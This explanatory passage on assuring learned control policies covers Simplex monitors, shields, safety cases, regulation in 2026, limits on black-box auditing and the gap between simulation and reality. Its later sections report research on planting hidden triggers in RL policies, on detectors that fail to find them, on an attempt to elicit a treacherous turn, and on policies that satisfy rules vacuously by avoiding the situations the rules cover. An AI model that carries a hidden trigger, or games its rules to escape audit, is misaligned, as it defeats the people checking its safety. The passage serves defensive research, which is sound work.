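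Supporters of runtime safeguards conclude that safety should not depend on the network always being right. They surround it with simpler parts that engineers can check by established methods and that can override its outputs. A safety case then combines the evidence about the network, the safeguards and the rest of the machine into one argument.

### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s for control software too complicated to verify. Sha compared it to the Boeing 777, whose normal flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747. With a learned policy, one control cycle runs as follows:

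1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes an action.
2. A monitor works out every state the machine could be in by the next cycle if it took that action.
3. If a verified backup controller could keep the machine safe from all of those states, the proposed action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the backup takes control.

Let K be the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. With F(s, a) as the state that follows when the machine takes action a in state s, the switching rule is

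allow a only if F(s, a) ∈ K

Suppose the machine starts in K. If the monitor allows an action, the next state is in K because of the rule. If the monitor blocks the action, the backup acts, and the next state is in K because the backup can keep the machine safe from that state too. The machine therefore never leaves K and never becomes unsafe.

This argument does not depend on the network's weights and would hold even for a policy that chose its actions at random, so Simplex is attractive for networks too large for any verification tool. Engineers need proofs only about the backup, for instance a barrier certificate, and about the monitor, which may be a short program. The guarantee covers safety but not usefulness, since a poor policy would leave the backup in control for most of the journey.

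Designers also need a rule for handing control back to the policy. If the policy regains control as soon as the machine is recoverable, it may have to give up control again in the next cycle, and the machine will jerk between the two controllers. A common remedy is to wait until the machine is recoverable with some margin.

### When the monitor has to act

A monitor that waits until the machine is in danger acts too late. Suppose a car approaches a stationary lorry at 10 metres per second, and its backup can brake at 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The distance it needs is

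v²/2a + vt = 10²/(2 × 5) + 10 × 0.2 = 10 + 2 = 12 metres

The monitor must therefore act when the lorry is 12 metres away or more. At 11 metres there is nothing wrong yet that a passenger would notice, but a collision is already unavoidable by braking. Small changes to the assumptions move the threshold:

| Change to the example | Distance at which the monitor must act |
|---|---|
| None | 12 m |
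| The policy accelerates at 2 m/s² during the delay | 12.9 m |
| The monitor checks the distance only every 0.1 s | 13 m |
| A wet road halves the braking | 22 m |
| The car travels at 20 m/s | 44 m |

If the road is wet and the monitor still acts at 12 metres, the car hits the lorry at about 7 metres per second. Engineers can avoid this by always assuming a wet road, but that slows the car even on dry days, limiting it to 7.3 metres per second when it is 12 metres from an obstacle.

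### Shields and filters

A shield applies the same idea to a machine with a finite list of states and actions. Suppose a robot shares a corridor with a cart. At each step the robot can advance by one cell, wait or retreat, while the cart either stands still or moves one cell towards the robot. A program works backwards from the collisions. It marks them first, then marks every state in which each of the robot's actions might lead to a marked state, and repeats this second step until it finds no more.

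In an endless corridor, the robot may take any action when the cart is three or more cells away. At two cells it may wait or retreat, and at one it must retreat. The shield either gives the policy this list of permitted actions or replaces any forbidden action it chooses with a permitted one.

If there is a wall somewhere behind the robot, the program marks every state as unsafe, because the cart might keep coming until the robot has nowhere to go. No shield can then guarantee safety unless engineers can justify a further assumption, such as that the cart stops in time. The calculation lets engineers discover this before they run the robot. But it has to consider every combination of positions, so it suffers from the same explosion in the number of states as formal verification.

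For continuous motion, engineers can turn a barrier certificate B into a filter, which looks for the action u closest to the policy's choice π(s) that keeps B at or below zero:

minimise (u − π(s))² subject to B(F(s, u)) ≤ 0

In continuous time, the constraint becomes dB/dt ≤ −λB. For example, suppose a robot is moving towards a wall at speed v, which it can change instantly, and must stay at least 1 metre away. If d is its distance from the wall in metres and B = 1 − d, the constraint is v ≤ λ(d − 1). With λ at 0.5 per second and the wall 5 metres away, the limit is 2 metres per second. The filter reduces a requested speed of 3 metres per second to 2 and leaves a request for 1.5 unchanged. As the robot gets closer, the limit falls smoothly, reaching zero at 1 metre from the wall.

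A car cannot change its speed instantly, so a barrier based on distance alone would eventually demand impossible braking. The braking calculation supplies a better one:

B = v²/10 + 0.2v − d

This is zero at a speed of 10 metres per second and a distance of 12 metres, and positive whenever the car is too close to stop. Simplex would give the backup full control of the car at that boundary, while a filter would change only the acceleration and leave the steering to the policy. The filter disrupts the journey less, but its correction depends on an accurate model of how the car responds to every command, and the policy keeps driving in situations that may not have been in its training.

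### What defeats a safeguard

The proof for Simplex assumes that the monitor has the machine's true state, but in practice the monitor has to estimate it. If a sensor reports the lorry as 3 metres further away than it is, the monitor acts when the lorry is 9 metres away, and the car hits it at about 5.5 metres per second. If the camera misses the lorry, the monitor does nothing. In Esen and Liao's simulated car park, the detector usually failed to recognise animals, and a monitor that relied on the same detector would have failed along with the policy. Designers therefore try to give the monitor its own sensors, such as a radar that measures distance without recognising objects.

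Some machines have no safe fallback. An aeroplane has to keep flying, and a walking robot that has started to fall may be unable to recover. A car can usually stop, though stopping in a motorway lane or on a level crossing is dangerous, and regulators have not settled what a car's fallback should achieve. In September 2026 the UK submitted a paper on this to the UN group on automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the paper lists open questions about what counts as a "mitigated risk condition" (the state a car should reach after a fault or on leaving its operating conditions) and what the car must do afterwards.

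Nobody can verify a human fallback in advance. Topcu and colleagues warn that handing control to an operator can itself cause failures. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want the UN rules to treat a driver as ready only if the driver can reach the controls and has responded appropriately to the handover. They also want the car to bring itself to a mitigated risk condition if there is too little time for a handover.

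Needless interventions are a less obvious problem. A monitor that checks ten times a second and is wrong once in 10,000 checks will brake for no reason about every 17 minutes, and the driver behind may not react in time. The indicators of danger are also imperfect. The European Commission tested possible indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, and the best reported was the distance to the vehicle ahead. When a crash and a stretch of normal driving were picked at random, the distance indicated more danger in the crash 88% of the time. The Commission intends such indicators for monitoring fleets, where an error does little harm. A simple threshold on that distance, if used to trigger emergency braking, would either miss crashes or interrupt a great deal of normal driving.

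Sometimes engineers cannot write equations for the danger, as with a robot arm near a knife, so the monitor has to be a learned model too. RedVLA's learned monitor missed a good deal of unsafe behaviour on new tasks. The Simplex argument does not apply to a learned monitor, which needs its own audit but may still be well worth having.

### How a safety case joins the evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about the whole system, such as "this car is acceptably unlikely to hit stationary obstacles on dry city roads at up to 10 metres per second". Its writers break that claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, including why the smaller claims together are enough. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, applies this to low-speed automated vehicles. Its safety case report contains evidence on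 the vehicle, its intended operation, the safety analysis, testing and the company's safety management, and an argument that this evidence is complete enough.

For the braking example, the smaller claims could be these:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If the monitor acts at 12 m or more, the car stops in time | Proof from the equations of motion |
| The car brakes at 5 m/s² or more within 0.2 s | Track tests with worn tyres and a full load |
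| The sensors almost always report an obstacle before it is 13 m away | Statistical tests, and an audit looking for objects and lighting that hide an obstacle |
| Needless braking is rare | Simulation and supervised driving |
| The car stops operating when the road becomes wet | Tests of its rain detection, and an audit of borderline weather |

The proof in the first row is certain but useless by itself, because it holds only if the second and third claims are true. The statistical tests quantify "almost always". Auditors try to refute a claim. If the adversary finds that the sensors overlook a grey trailer at dusk, both the third claim and the claim at the top lose their support. The developer then has to repair the sensors, exclude dusk from the operating conditions, or argue from data that such encounters are rare enough to accept.

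This arrangement also exposes assumptions that no team has taken responsibility for. The people who prove the stopping distance may never have met the people who buy the tyres, but writing down the second claim makes someone responsible for it.

But a safety case depends on the honesty of its writers, who usually work for the company that wants approval. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An auditor with a reason to look for failures is one protection against this. There is also no accepted formula for combining a proof, ten million simulated miles and a failed attack, so somebody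 has to judge whether the evidence as a whole is enough.

### UL 4600 and AMLAS

UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020, is a standard for the safety cases of autonomous products such as driverless cars. It lists the subjects a case must address, from sensor faults to maintenance and the behaviour of people around the vehicle, and gives many examples of hazards that developers tend to forget. It requires an independent assessment, and measurements in service that would show if a claim in the case had become false. It does not set a maximum crash rate or a required number of test miles. A developer can use an audit or a proof as evidence, but must explain why that evidence is sufficient.

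AMLAS, a method from the University of York, covers the learned component in more detail. Its name stands for "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems", and it has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the safety case:

1. Define what the component does in the system and which system hazards it can contribute to.
2. Turn these into requirements for the model, such as detecting a pedestrian at 13 metres in any permitted lighting.
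3. Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Justify how the developers trained and selected the model.
5. Verify the model against its requirements, by tests, formal methods or both.
6. Show that it still meets them once it is installed in the system.

An audit fits best into the fifth stage. AMLAS calls for keeping the data for that stage from the developers, for the same reason that an auditor should be independent of them. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* adapts the method to reinforcement learning, where a simulator largely replaces a fixed data set. Separate guidance from the University of York covers the safety of the whole autonomous system and recommends consulting other guidance alongside it.

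### What authorities require in late 2026

Fisher and colleagues describe certification as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one, in which an independent body decides whether a system complies with regulations. The evidence a developer must produce therefore depends on the regulations, and most regulations for learned policies are new or unfinished.

| Rules | Status | Safety case | Testing | Adversarial search | Formal proof |
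|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185, automated driving | Approved, not yet in force | Required | Required in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Not required | Not required |
| EASA, machine learning in aviation | Draft | Link to the aircraft's safety assessment | Required, including robustness tests | Not required | Not required |
| US federal rules for cars | No rule specific to automated driving | Not required | Only for existing vehicle standards | Not required | Not required |
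| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, full scheme planned for 2027 | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Not required by the Act | Not required by the Act |

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, in two closely related texts. Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale, and Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the United Nations' legal notice for Regulation 185 (2026) is dated 30 July and gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027.

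Both texts centre on the safety case. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record data and monitor their vehicles after release. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, finds no numerical performance requirements in it. One provision is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS means the automated driving system. Taken literally, this is a universal claim that nobody could prove for city traffic. In practice, manufacturers have to demonstrate the absence of "unreasonable risk", with no figure for how much risk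 is unreasonable.

The rules are more specific about test coverage. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs, though Foretellix sells coverage-measurement software and so has an interest in stressing them. Paragraph 7.3.2.16(a) of Regulation 185 requires the safety case to explain the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage" (ODD means operational design domain). The manufacturer chooses the targets, and the assessor judges whether they are reasonable. Tests must include conditions at and beyond the edges of the ODD, and manufacturers must use "appropriate techniques" to explore the range of conditions. Adversarial search would be an obvious technique, but manufacturers can comply without it.

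Assessors can also run their own confirmatory tests. Under a European Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they may use the system description and the claims in the safety case to choose scenarios, and may run them in simulation. These tests are the closest the rules come to an outside audit. They could become a real audit if assessors looked for the weakest claim, but a handful of tests to confirm the manufacturer's results would be much less demanding. For safeguards, a June 2026 proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers describe how the system responds to failures, including by fallback, redundancy or diverse systems, but would let them choose the design.

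None of this is specific to learned policies. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN group to consider whether "end-to-end" systems, in which one model does everything from perception to decisions, need separate requirements. Japan was concerned that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect and reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. China plans national rules based on the global text, with more detailed provisions. The European Union already has a type-approval regulation for automated driving, which sets parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging a manufacturer's safety concept and simulation results.

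In aviation, EASA wants evidence that an AI system performs safely within its declared domain. This includes requirements, verification, robustness testing, performance monitoring and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment, the established analysis of how failures could endanger an aircraft. An adversarial search or a proof could supply part of this evidence. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA's November 2025 draft covers AI that assists people or works with them, and that a second proposal, planned for 2026, will apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. The 2025 draft does not cover a policy that flies an aircraft without human oversight.

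The United States supported the global text, but Sidley considers it almost certain that the country will not adopt it as federal law. Federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with an argument about unreasonable risk. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains that a country that cannot adopt such a text must tell the UN forum why. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced testing methods, and will take comments until July 2027. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles. For now, NHTSA gets most of its information after release, through crash reporting requirements that it moved to renew in 2026. It can also press for recalls, and Waymo has had several.

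Britain has set the most explicit standard for comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a stricter standard than the average driver in Waymo's benchmark, and it is harder to measure. The Act leaves most of the evidence requirements to later regulations, and in 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme in place in the second half of 2027. The government already asks organisations to prepare a safety case before they test on public roads, through a code of practice that is not law.

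## How much does an audit that finds nothing show?

After Shi and colleagues retrained their walking robot, a new adversary could not make it fall. An auditor would count this as evidence that the repaired policy is safe, but a critic would say it reflects the limits of that adversary and that a better one might have succeeded.

Bayes' rule shows what they disagree about. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a policy has a serious fault, and let d be the probability that the audit finds such a fault if it exists. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to

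p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If a policy has a 20% chance of containing a fault before the audit, a clean result lowers that chance to 2.4% when the audit has a 90% chance of detecting the fault, but only to 18.4% when it has a 10% chance. Auditors who rely on a clean result assume that the chance of detection is high. Critics reply that auditors seldom measure it, and that for some kinds of fault no feasible search can make it high.

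### A limit on searching by query

In *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) prove a theorem that supports the critics. They start from the fact that many policies can earn the same, or nearly the same, training reward and differ only in states they seldom reach. An auditor who wants to know how a released policy behaves in those states must work out which of these policies it is.

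In their model, the auditor picks a state and learns exactly what the policy would do there. This is generous, since a real auditor may be unable to put the machine in an arbitrary state. There are M candidate policies, all equally likely. In any one state, nearly all of them behave the same way and at most b behave differently. The auditor makes n queries and then names a policy. The probability of naming the right one is at most

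(nb + 1)/M

The proof is short. Each query can expose at most b candidates, so n queries can expose at most nb. The released policy is one of these with probability nb/M, and then the auditor may identify it. Otherwise every answer has been the common one, at least M − nb candidates remain, and nothing distinguishes them. A guess is then right with probability at most 1/(M − nb). The total is

nb/M + (M − nb)/M × 1/(M − nb) = (nb + 1)/M

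Choosing the queries at random doesn't help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies and none of those beats the bound.

With M = 1,000,000 and b = 1, an auditor who wants to be right 95% of the time needs 949,999 queries. Ten thousand queries give a 1% chance of being right. A million candidates is plausible. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the road is wet or the sun is low, have 1,048,576 combinations, and a policy might misbehave in just one of them. Each additional condition doubles both the number of combinations and the number of queries needed.

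Shihab and colleagues measure this variety by "Rashomon capacity", a term borrowed from work on predictive models that are equally accurate but disagree. They describe each policy by the share of time it spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted by γ. Two policies are close if these shares differ by at most 1 − γ in total variation (half the sum of the absolute differences). The capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of groups that covers all the near-optimal policies, where every policy in a group is close to the group's centre. A million clearly distinct policies have a capacity of about 20 bits. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the capacity.

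### A case that reaches the limit

The paper constructs a control problem that meets the theorem's conditions, since the theorem would matter little if none did. Each episode starts at a junction that sends the policy at random into one of M long branches. The policy's actions in a branch affect neither its reward nor where it goes next. Policy number i takes action 1 throughout branch i and action 0 in all the others. All M policies therefore earn the maximum reward, and a query in branch j reveals only whether the audited policy is number j. Action 1 is harmless here, but the argument would be the same if it caused a crash that the training reward did not register.

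In random testing, an ordinary episode enters the odd branch with probability 1/M. When M is a million, the 3/e rule therefore gives about three million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the odd action. An auditor who chooses states needs about 950,000 queries, an improvement of only about three times. On the simulated humanoid, the guided search of Uesato and colleagues was thousands of times faster than random testing because falls from some poses helped to predict falls from others, whereas in the hidden-branch problem an answer from one branch does not help to predict the others.

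*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) reaches a similar limit by a different construction. A hash function scatters the inputs that trigger unsafe behaviour across the input space without any pattern, so each input has probability ε of being a trigger. A tester who makes m queries then finds a trigger with probability at most mε, even if they use earlier answers to choose each query. If ε is one in a million, 1,000 queries give at most a 0.1% chance of finding a trigger. If triggers depend on a secret key, a tester who has neither the key nor another way to generate valid triggers has almost no chance of finding one with realistic computing power, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

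### When the answers are noisy

Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and a real auditor sees one action at a time. For this case Shihab and colleagues consider M places where a trigger might be. Normally the policy draws its action from a distribution p₀, but at a trigger it draws from p₁. The auditor has to decide whether there is a trigger at all. Each sample taken at the trigger contributes on average

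β = Σ p₀ ln(p₀/p₁)

units of evidence, where the sum runs over the possible actions. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is small when the two distributions are similar. Since the auditor does not know which place to watch, n samples amount to only n/M per place on average, and to nβ/M units of evidence. A test whose two error rates add up to at most a third therefore needs a number of samples of order M/β.

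The researchers then measured β for policies they had trained either to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze or to play a simplified version of the video game Breakout. They created the triggers by changing the policy's action at a chosen waypoint or screen.

| Policy and trigger | Places M | β | M/β | Samples for a practical scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze robot, slight change of action | 160 | 0.02 | 8,000 | 203,007 |
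| Maze robot, larger change of action | 160 | 0.5 | 320 | 8,121 |
| Breakout, different action | 10,000 | 3.61 | 2,773 | 127,688 |

The last column includes a cautious allowance for false alarms when testing many places. The formula is clearly too optimistic for Breakout, since 2,773 samples cannot cover a third of the 10,000 screens. Still, a simulator can handle all of these sample counts. One query per place would be enough without noise, but with noise the practical scans take about 13 to 1,270 samples per place. That is manageable when the list of suspicious places is short, and the difficulty arises when nobody can list them.

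### Why many policies can still be easy to audit

Shihab and colleagues give a counterexample to show that having many near-optimal policies is not enough to make auditing hard. On an 8 × 8 grid, 3,432 shortest paths lead from one corner to the opposite one, but an auditor can learn the policy's whole path in 14 queries by asking for each move in turn. The first query alone rules out half of the paths. In the hidden-branch problem with 1,024 candidates, a 90% chance of success takes 921 queries because each query usually rules out only one candidate.

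The bound is also limited to black-box queries and a particular class of candidate policies. The researchers built the hidden-branch problem to isolate the difficulty and do not claim that ordinary control tasks resemble it. Srivastava likewise warns that a worst-case construction does not show that typical trained models contain such triggers.

The assumption that all candidates are equally likely matters just as much. If clues give an auditor good reason to put 90% of the probability on 1,000 of the million candidates, 1,000 queries give about a 90% chance of success. Engineers often have such clues. A robot that falls under a hard push will usually stagger under a lighter one, and a car that brakes too late for one lorry will probably brake too late for another. The theorem limits what an auditor can find without such clues, but it doesn't show how often they exist.

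### The clue that learned search relies on

The failure predictor of Uesato and colleagues works only if weaker versions of a policy fail "in related ways" to the finished one. They did not prove this, but they checked it. They ran 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million random humanoid episodes to find the true failure rates, and their guided estimates converged on those rates. If the predictor had badly underrated a large group of failures, the importance weights would have made the estimates erratic, so it seems to have covered the important failures on these two tasks.

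Two reasonable audits that differ only slightly in method can reach opposite conclusions about the same policies. Replaying the failures recorded in training, a simpler method tried for comparison, works only if the same starting conditions cause failures again. In driving, the natural distribution could produce fewer than 20 of the recorded conditions, and none made the finished policies crash. An auditor who stopped there would have reported all five policies as clean. But all five did crash. Depending on the policy, random testing found a crash about once in 200 to 2,700 episodes, and guided search needed an average of only 3 to 11 episodes to find one.

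The assumption is least plausible for faults that appear late. If someone plants a trigger by fine-tuning the policy after ordinary training, earlier versions don't contain it. A weakness caused by a late change to the reward could be missing from the records for the same reason. The method offers some protection, because a predictor trained on weaker versions tends to overestimate risk, and the type of network used for the humanoid raises its estimate for situations unlike any in its training data.

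### Triggers in trained policies

Researchers have deliberately put hidden triggers in trained policies. *The TrojAI Software Framework* (2020) describes an agent for the Atari game Boxing that averaged 52.22 points over 100 ordinary games and −62.69 when a trigger was present. Someone who tested it only on ordinary games would have seen a strong player.

Later triggers did not require tampering with the agent's inputs. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a programme run by the research agency of the US intelligence services, describes a simulated wheeled robot that drives to a target and avoids an obstacle. Other machines wander about the scene, and when they move in a certain formation around the robot, such as flanking or tailing it, the robot heads for the obstacle instead. A few accomplices in ordinary cars might be able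 to produce such a trigger on a road.

It is much less clear whether triggers like these arise without an attacker. The programme's evaluators tried to get reinforcement learning to produce a "treacherous turn", in which an agent behaves well until misbehaviour becomes safe for it, by rewarding such a turn in simple environments. They never saw one emerge from training, though they could easily plant one. However, Reese and colleagues report that AI models often develop exploitable weaknesses on their own by learning wrong shortcuts from their data. The researchers call these weaknesses "natural trojans".

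### What weights, references and narrower classes change

The bound does not apply to an auditor who can read the weights, because that auditor is not limited to queries. For small networks, formal verification can cover every trigger in a stated set of observations, while statistical methods do not require such a set. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, to the weights of suspect models, including policies trained by reinforcement learning. This method checks for the pattern that planting a trigger leaves in the weights, so the auditor does not need to find the trigger.

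In the programme's tests, teams submitted detectors that judged whether a policy contained a planted trigger. The table includes only detectors that met a minimum standard, so it shows what the better ones could do. The score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen policy with a trigger as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

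| Task | Trigger | Policies | Detectors | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross a grid without entering lava | Lava squares in a cross | 296 | 19 | 0.989 |
| Find the object seen earlier | Pattern of wall colours | 48 | 17 | 0.947 |
| Drive to a target past an obstacle | Formation of other machines | 80 | 8 | 0.950 |

These are good scores for faults that random testing would be unlikely to reveal, but they are not good enough to clear a policy for release. The detailed results imply that about 13% of the verdicts on the memory task and 10% on the driving task were wrong. Detectors also did worse on more capable policies, which developers are more likely to release. They were 84% accurate on driving policies that succeeded at least 98.5% of the time and 94% accurate on the other driving policies.

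The teams also developed their detectors using policies that the organisers had labelled as clean or poisoned. An auditor who receives only one finished policy would have to train a similar collection, which requires the simulator and the training recipe. Detectors did worse on larger models, scoring below 0.6 in a 2024 round on large language models. Many vision-language-action models are built on language models, so success with small policies may not carry over to them.

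Auditing is easier when a policy has been fine-tuned from one known to be clean, because the auditor can subtract the old weights from the new and examine the difference. Reese and colleagues found this so much easier that they trained policies from scratch wherever they could, to keep the test hard.

Developers can also use a reference during training. Shihab and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward:

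V(π) − λ · TV(π, π₀)

Here V is the usual expected reward, π₀ is the trusted policy, and TV is the total variation distance between how the two policies divide their time. If π₀ is optimal, any policy within α of the best penalised score is at a TV distance of at most α/λ from π₀. On a 6 × 6 grid with 252 shortest paths and α = 0.01, 16 paths are within α of the best penalised score when λ = 0.02, and only one is when λ = 0.1.

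This narrows the search but does not rule out rare faults. With α/λ at 0.001, a policy may still behave quite differently from the reference 0.1% of the time, and a hidden trigger may need far less time than that. The researchers also note that someone has to establish that the reference can be trusted.

Restricting the class of policies has a similar effect. If a training process could have produced only 1,000 distinct policies, 949 queries are enough for a 95% chance under the same assumptions. But the auditor then relies on the developer's account of the process, and a policy that an attacker has altered may not be among those 1,000.

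### Rules that hold because nothing tests them

An audit can also find nothing because the situation a rule covers never arises. If a rule requires a car to pull over whenever an ambulance approaches, the rule holds vacuously, as logicians say, in every episode without an ambulance, even if the car would not pull over for one.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, measured how often this happens to policies trained to follow such rules. One test used FrozenLake, a standard problem in which an agent has to cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole. Bacchiani added a rule in temporal logic:

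always (activation square → eventually reset square)

The agent can reach the goal in eight moves either by crossing the activation square and then the reset square or by avoiding the activation square. Both routes satisfy the rule and earn the same reward, but only the first shows that the agent resets when it should.

Bacchiani tells them apart by asking whether a successful run would still satisfy the rule if resetting were impossible. If it would, the reset requirement made no difference in that run. A policy's vacuity is the share of its successful runs in which the requirement made no difference, and its excess vacuity is its vacuity minus the average for other policies that perform equally well.

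Excess vacuity depended on how the policies were rewarded. Of 50 policies rewarded only at the end of an episode for satisfying the rules, 44 had positive excess vacuity, and the average was +0.237 (95% interval 0.145 to 0.325). With an additional reward for progress towards satisfying the rules, the average was −0.165. So a common way of training a policy to obey a rule made it more likely to avoid situations where the rule applies. Avoiding them may be safe, but it leaves the reviewer with no evidence about what the policy does when it can't avoid them.

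In Taxi, another standard problem, the rule required a visit to a maintenance point after a warning. Every learned policy avoided the warning, so none had to make the visit. In a simulated water tank, by contrast, the rules for switching the valve regularly applied to the policies trained on them, so finding no violations was real evidence that the policies followed the rules.

A reviewer might test whether a rule influenced training by weakening the rule, retraining and comparing the two policies. Bacchiani proves that this can mislead. If some policy satisfies the original rule with certainty, it also satisfies the weaker one and is optimal for both, so the two trained policies may differ only because training reached different optima. Of 4,526 parts of 173 published specifications, only 631 passed a basic screen for this kind of test. These figures describe the specifications, not how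 often trained policies comply vacuously.

The environments are small enough for exact calculation, and Bacchiani accepts that larger ones would need estimates from samples. The practical advice to add tests that force the trigger to occur applies easily to larger environments too. An audit report can also state how many episodes exercised each rule. If a car drives 300,000 episodes without a failure and meets an ambulance in 60 of them, the result supports a failure rate below one in 100,000 for driving in general, but only a rate below about 5% for pulling over when it meets an ambulance.

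### Scoring auditors on planted faults

The dispute about clean audits is partly empirical, because d can be measured. To measure it, evaluators would train a set of policies, plant faults in some of them, and keep the list of faults secret. Auditors would receive the policies with a stated level of access and a fixed budget of episodes and computing time. For each auditor and budget, the evaluators would report the share of faults the auditor missed and the number of clean policies it wrongly reported as faulty.

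The intelligence agency's programme already had much of this infrastructure. The US standards institute NIST kept the test policies on its own servers and ran the teams' detectors there. Teams could submit about twice a day and might have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error, so the organisers held back another set to check for this. NIST has published a collection of the driving policies as *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024), so auditors could practise on them. But the programme scored verdicts on whole policies, mostly by ROC-AUC. An adversarial search should instead produce the conditions that cause the failure, and it should be scored on how its miss rate falls as the budget grows.

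By the rule of three, an auditor who finds all of 30 planted faults has shown, with 95% confidence, a miss rate below about 10%. Showing a rate below 1% requires finding all of about 300. Either result applies only to faults like the planted ones. An auditor may find nearly every weakness that shows up in near misses but almost no isolated triggers, so a single average over both kinds would hide the missed triggers that critics worry about.

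Planted faults may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise in training. Evaluators can check this by adding policies whose natural failure rates they have measured by brute force, as Uesato and colleagues did with millions of random episodes. This takes a lot of computation, but they need to do it only once per policy and can then use that policy to score any number of auditors.

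## Does a result about a model hold for the real machine?

Audits usually search a simulator, and proofs about closed loops concern equations. If the model differs from the real machine, even an audit that missed nothing can be wrong about the machine, in either direction. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) call it false confidence when a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when a failure occurs only in simulation.

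All sides in this debate agree that models are imperfect. Supporters of formal verification argue that a proof's assumptions are at least explicit, so engineers can check them. Critics reply that these assumptions are usually false for a car driving among pedestrians, and that nobody should release a car because of a proof that rests on false assumptions. Those who rely on simulators argue that a simulator is good enough if its results match real results.

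### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-studied example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for drones. Its inputs are the distance, direction and heading of an intruding aircraft, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and its own previous advisory. It chooses one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second), or "clear of conflict", which calls for no turn.

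The designers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues describe the table in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance* as a grid of 120 million situations with a score for each advisory, or 600 million numbers. Engineers had shrunk it from hundreds of gigabytes to about two by removing entries where neighbouring values hardly differed. Even two gigabytes may be too much for the certified computers on a drone, so researchers trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, and together they take up about 5 megabytes.

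The networks only approximate the table, so their advice needs checking. The 2017 paper on Reluplex, an early verification tool, lists ten properties to test. One requires a network to command a turn whenever the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The ACAS Xu problems that competition tools now solve within minutes come from this set.

All ten properties are open-loop, meaning each covers a single decision. A network that commanded a left turn one second and an equal right turn the next would satisfy the head-on property every time, yet the drone would fly almost straight at the intruder. A sensible turn may also come too late for a slow drone. Keeping the aircraft apart depends on every decision in the encounter and on how the drone responds.

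### Ten encounters proved safe

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues defined ten closed-loop properties. Each describes two aircraft on a collision course, such as an intruder catching up from behind on the left, or one approaching head-on from 120,000 feet away. The drone may start anywhere in a rectangle of 10,000 by 400 feet and must never come within 500 feet of the intruder. Two verification tools, nnenum and NNV, proved all ten properties. The first took about three minutes per property, and the second took about 39 hours.

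These proofs cover only a small part of what the system must handle. They assume that both aircraft fly at fixed speeds and at the same altitude, and that the intruder never turns. The same-altitude case involves only five of the 45 networks. The researchers intended the properties to challenge verification tools, not to cover every encounter.

In a simulated encounter where the intruder chases the drone from behind, the two tools also gave positions for the drone that differed by an average of about 240 feet in one direction. At one step the tools had issued different advisories, possibly because of small differences in how they solve the equations of motion. The drone was safe in both simulations. But if two programs can differ this much on what is supposed to be the same model, a real aircraft may differ from both.

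### Working backwards from a collision

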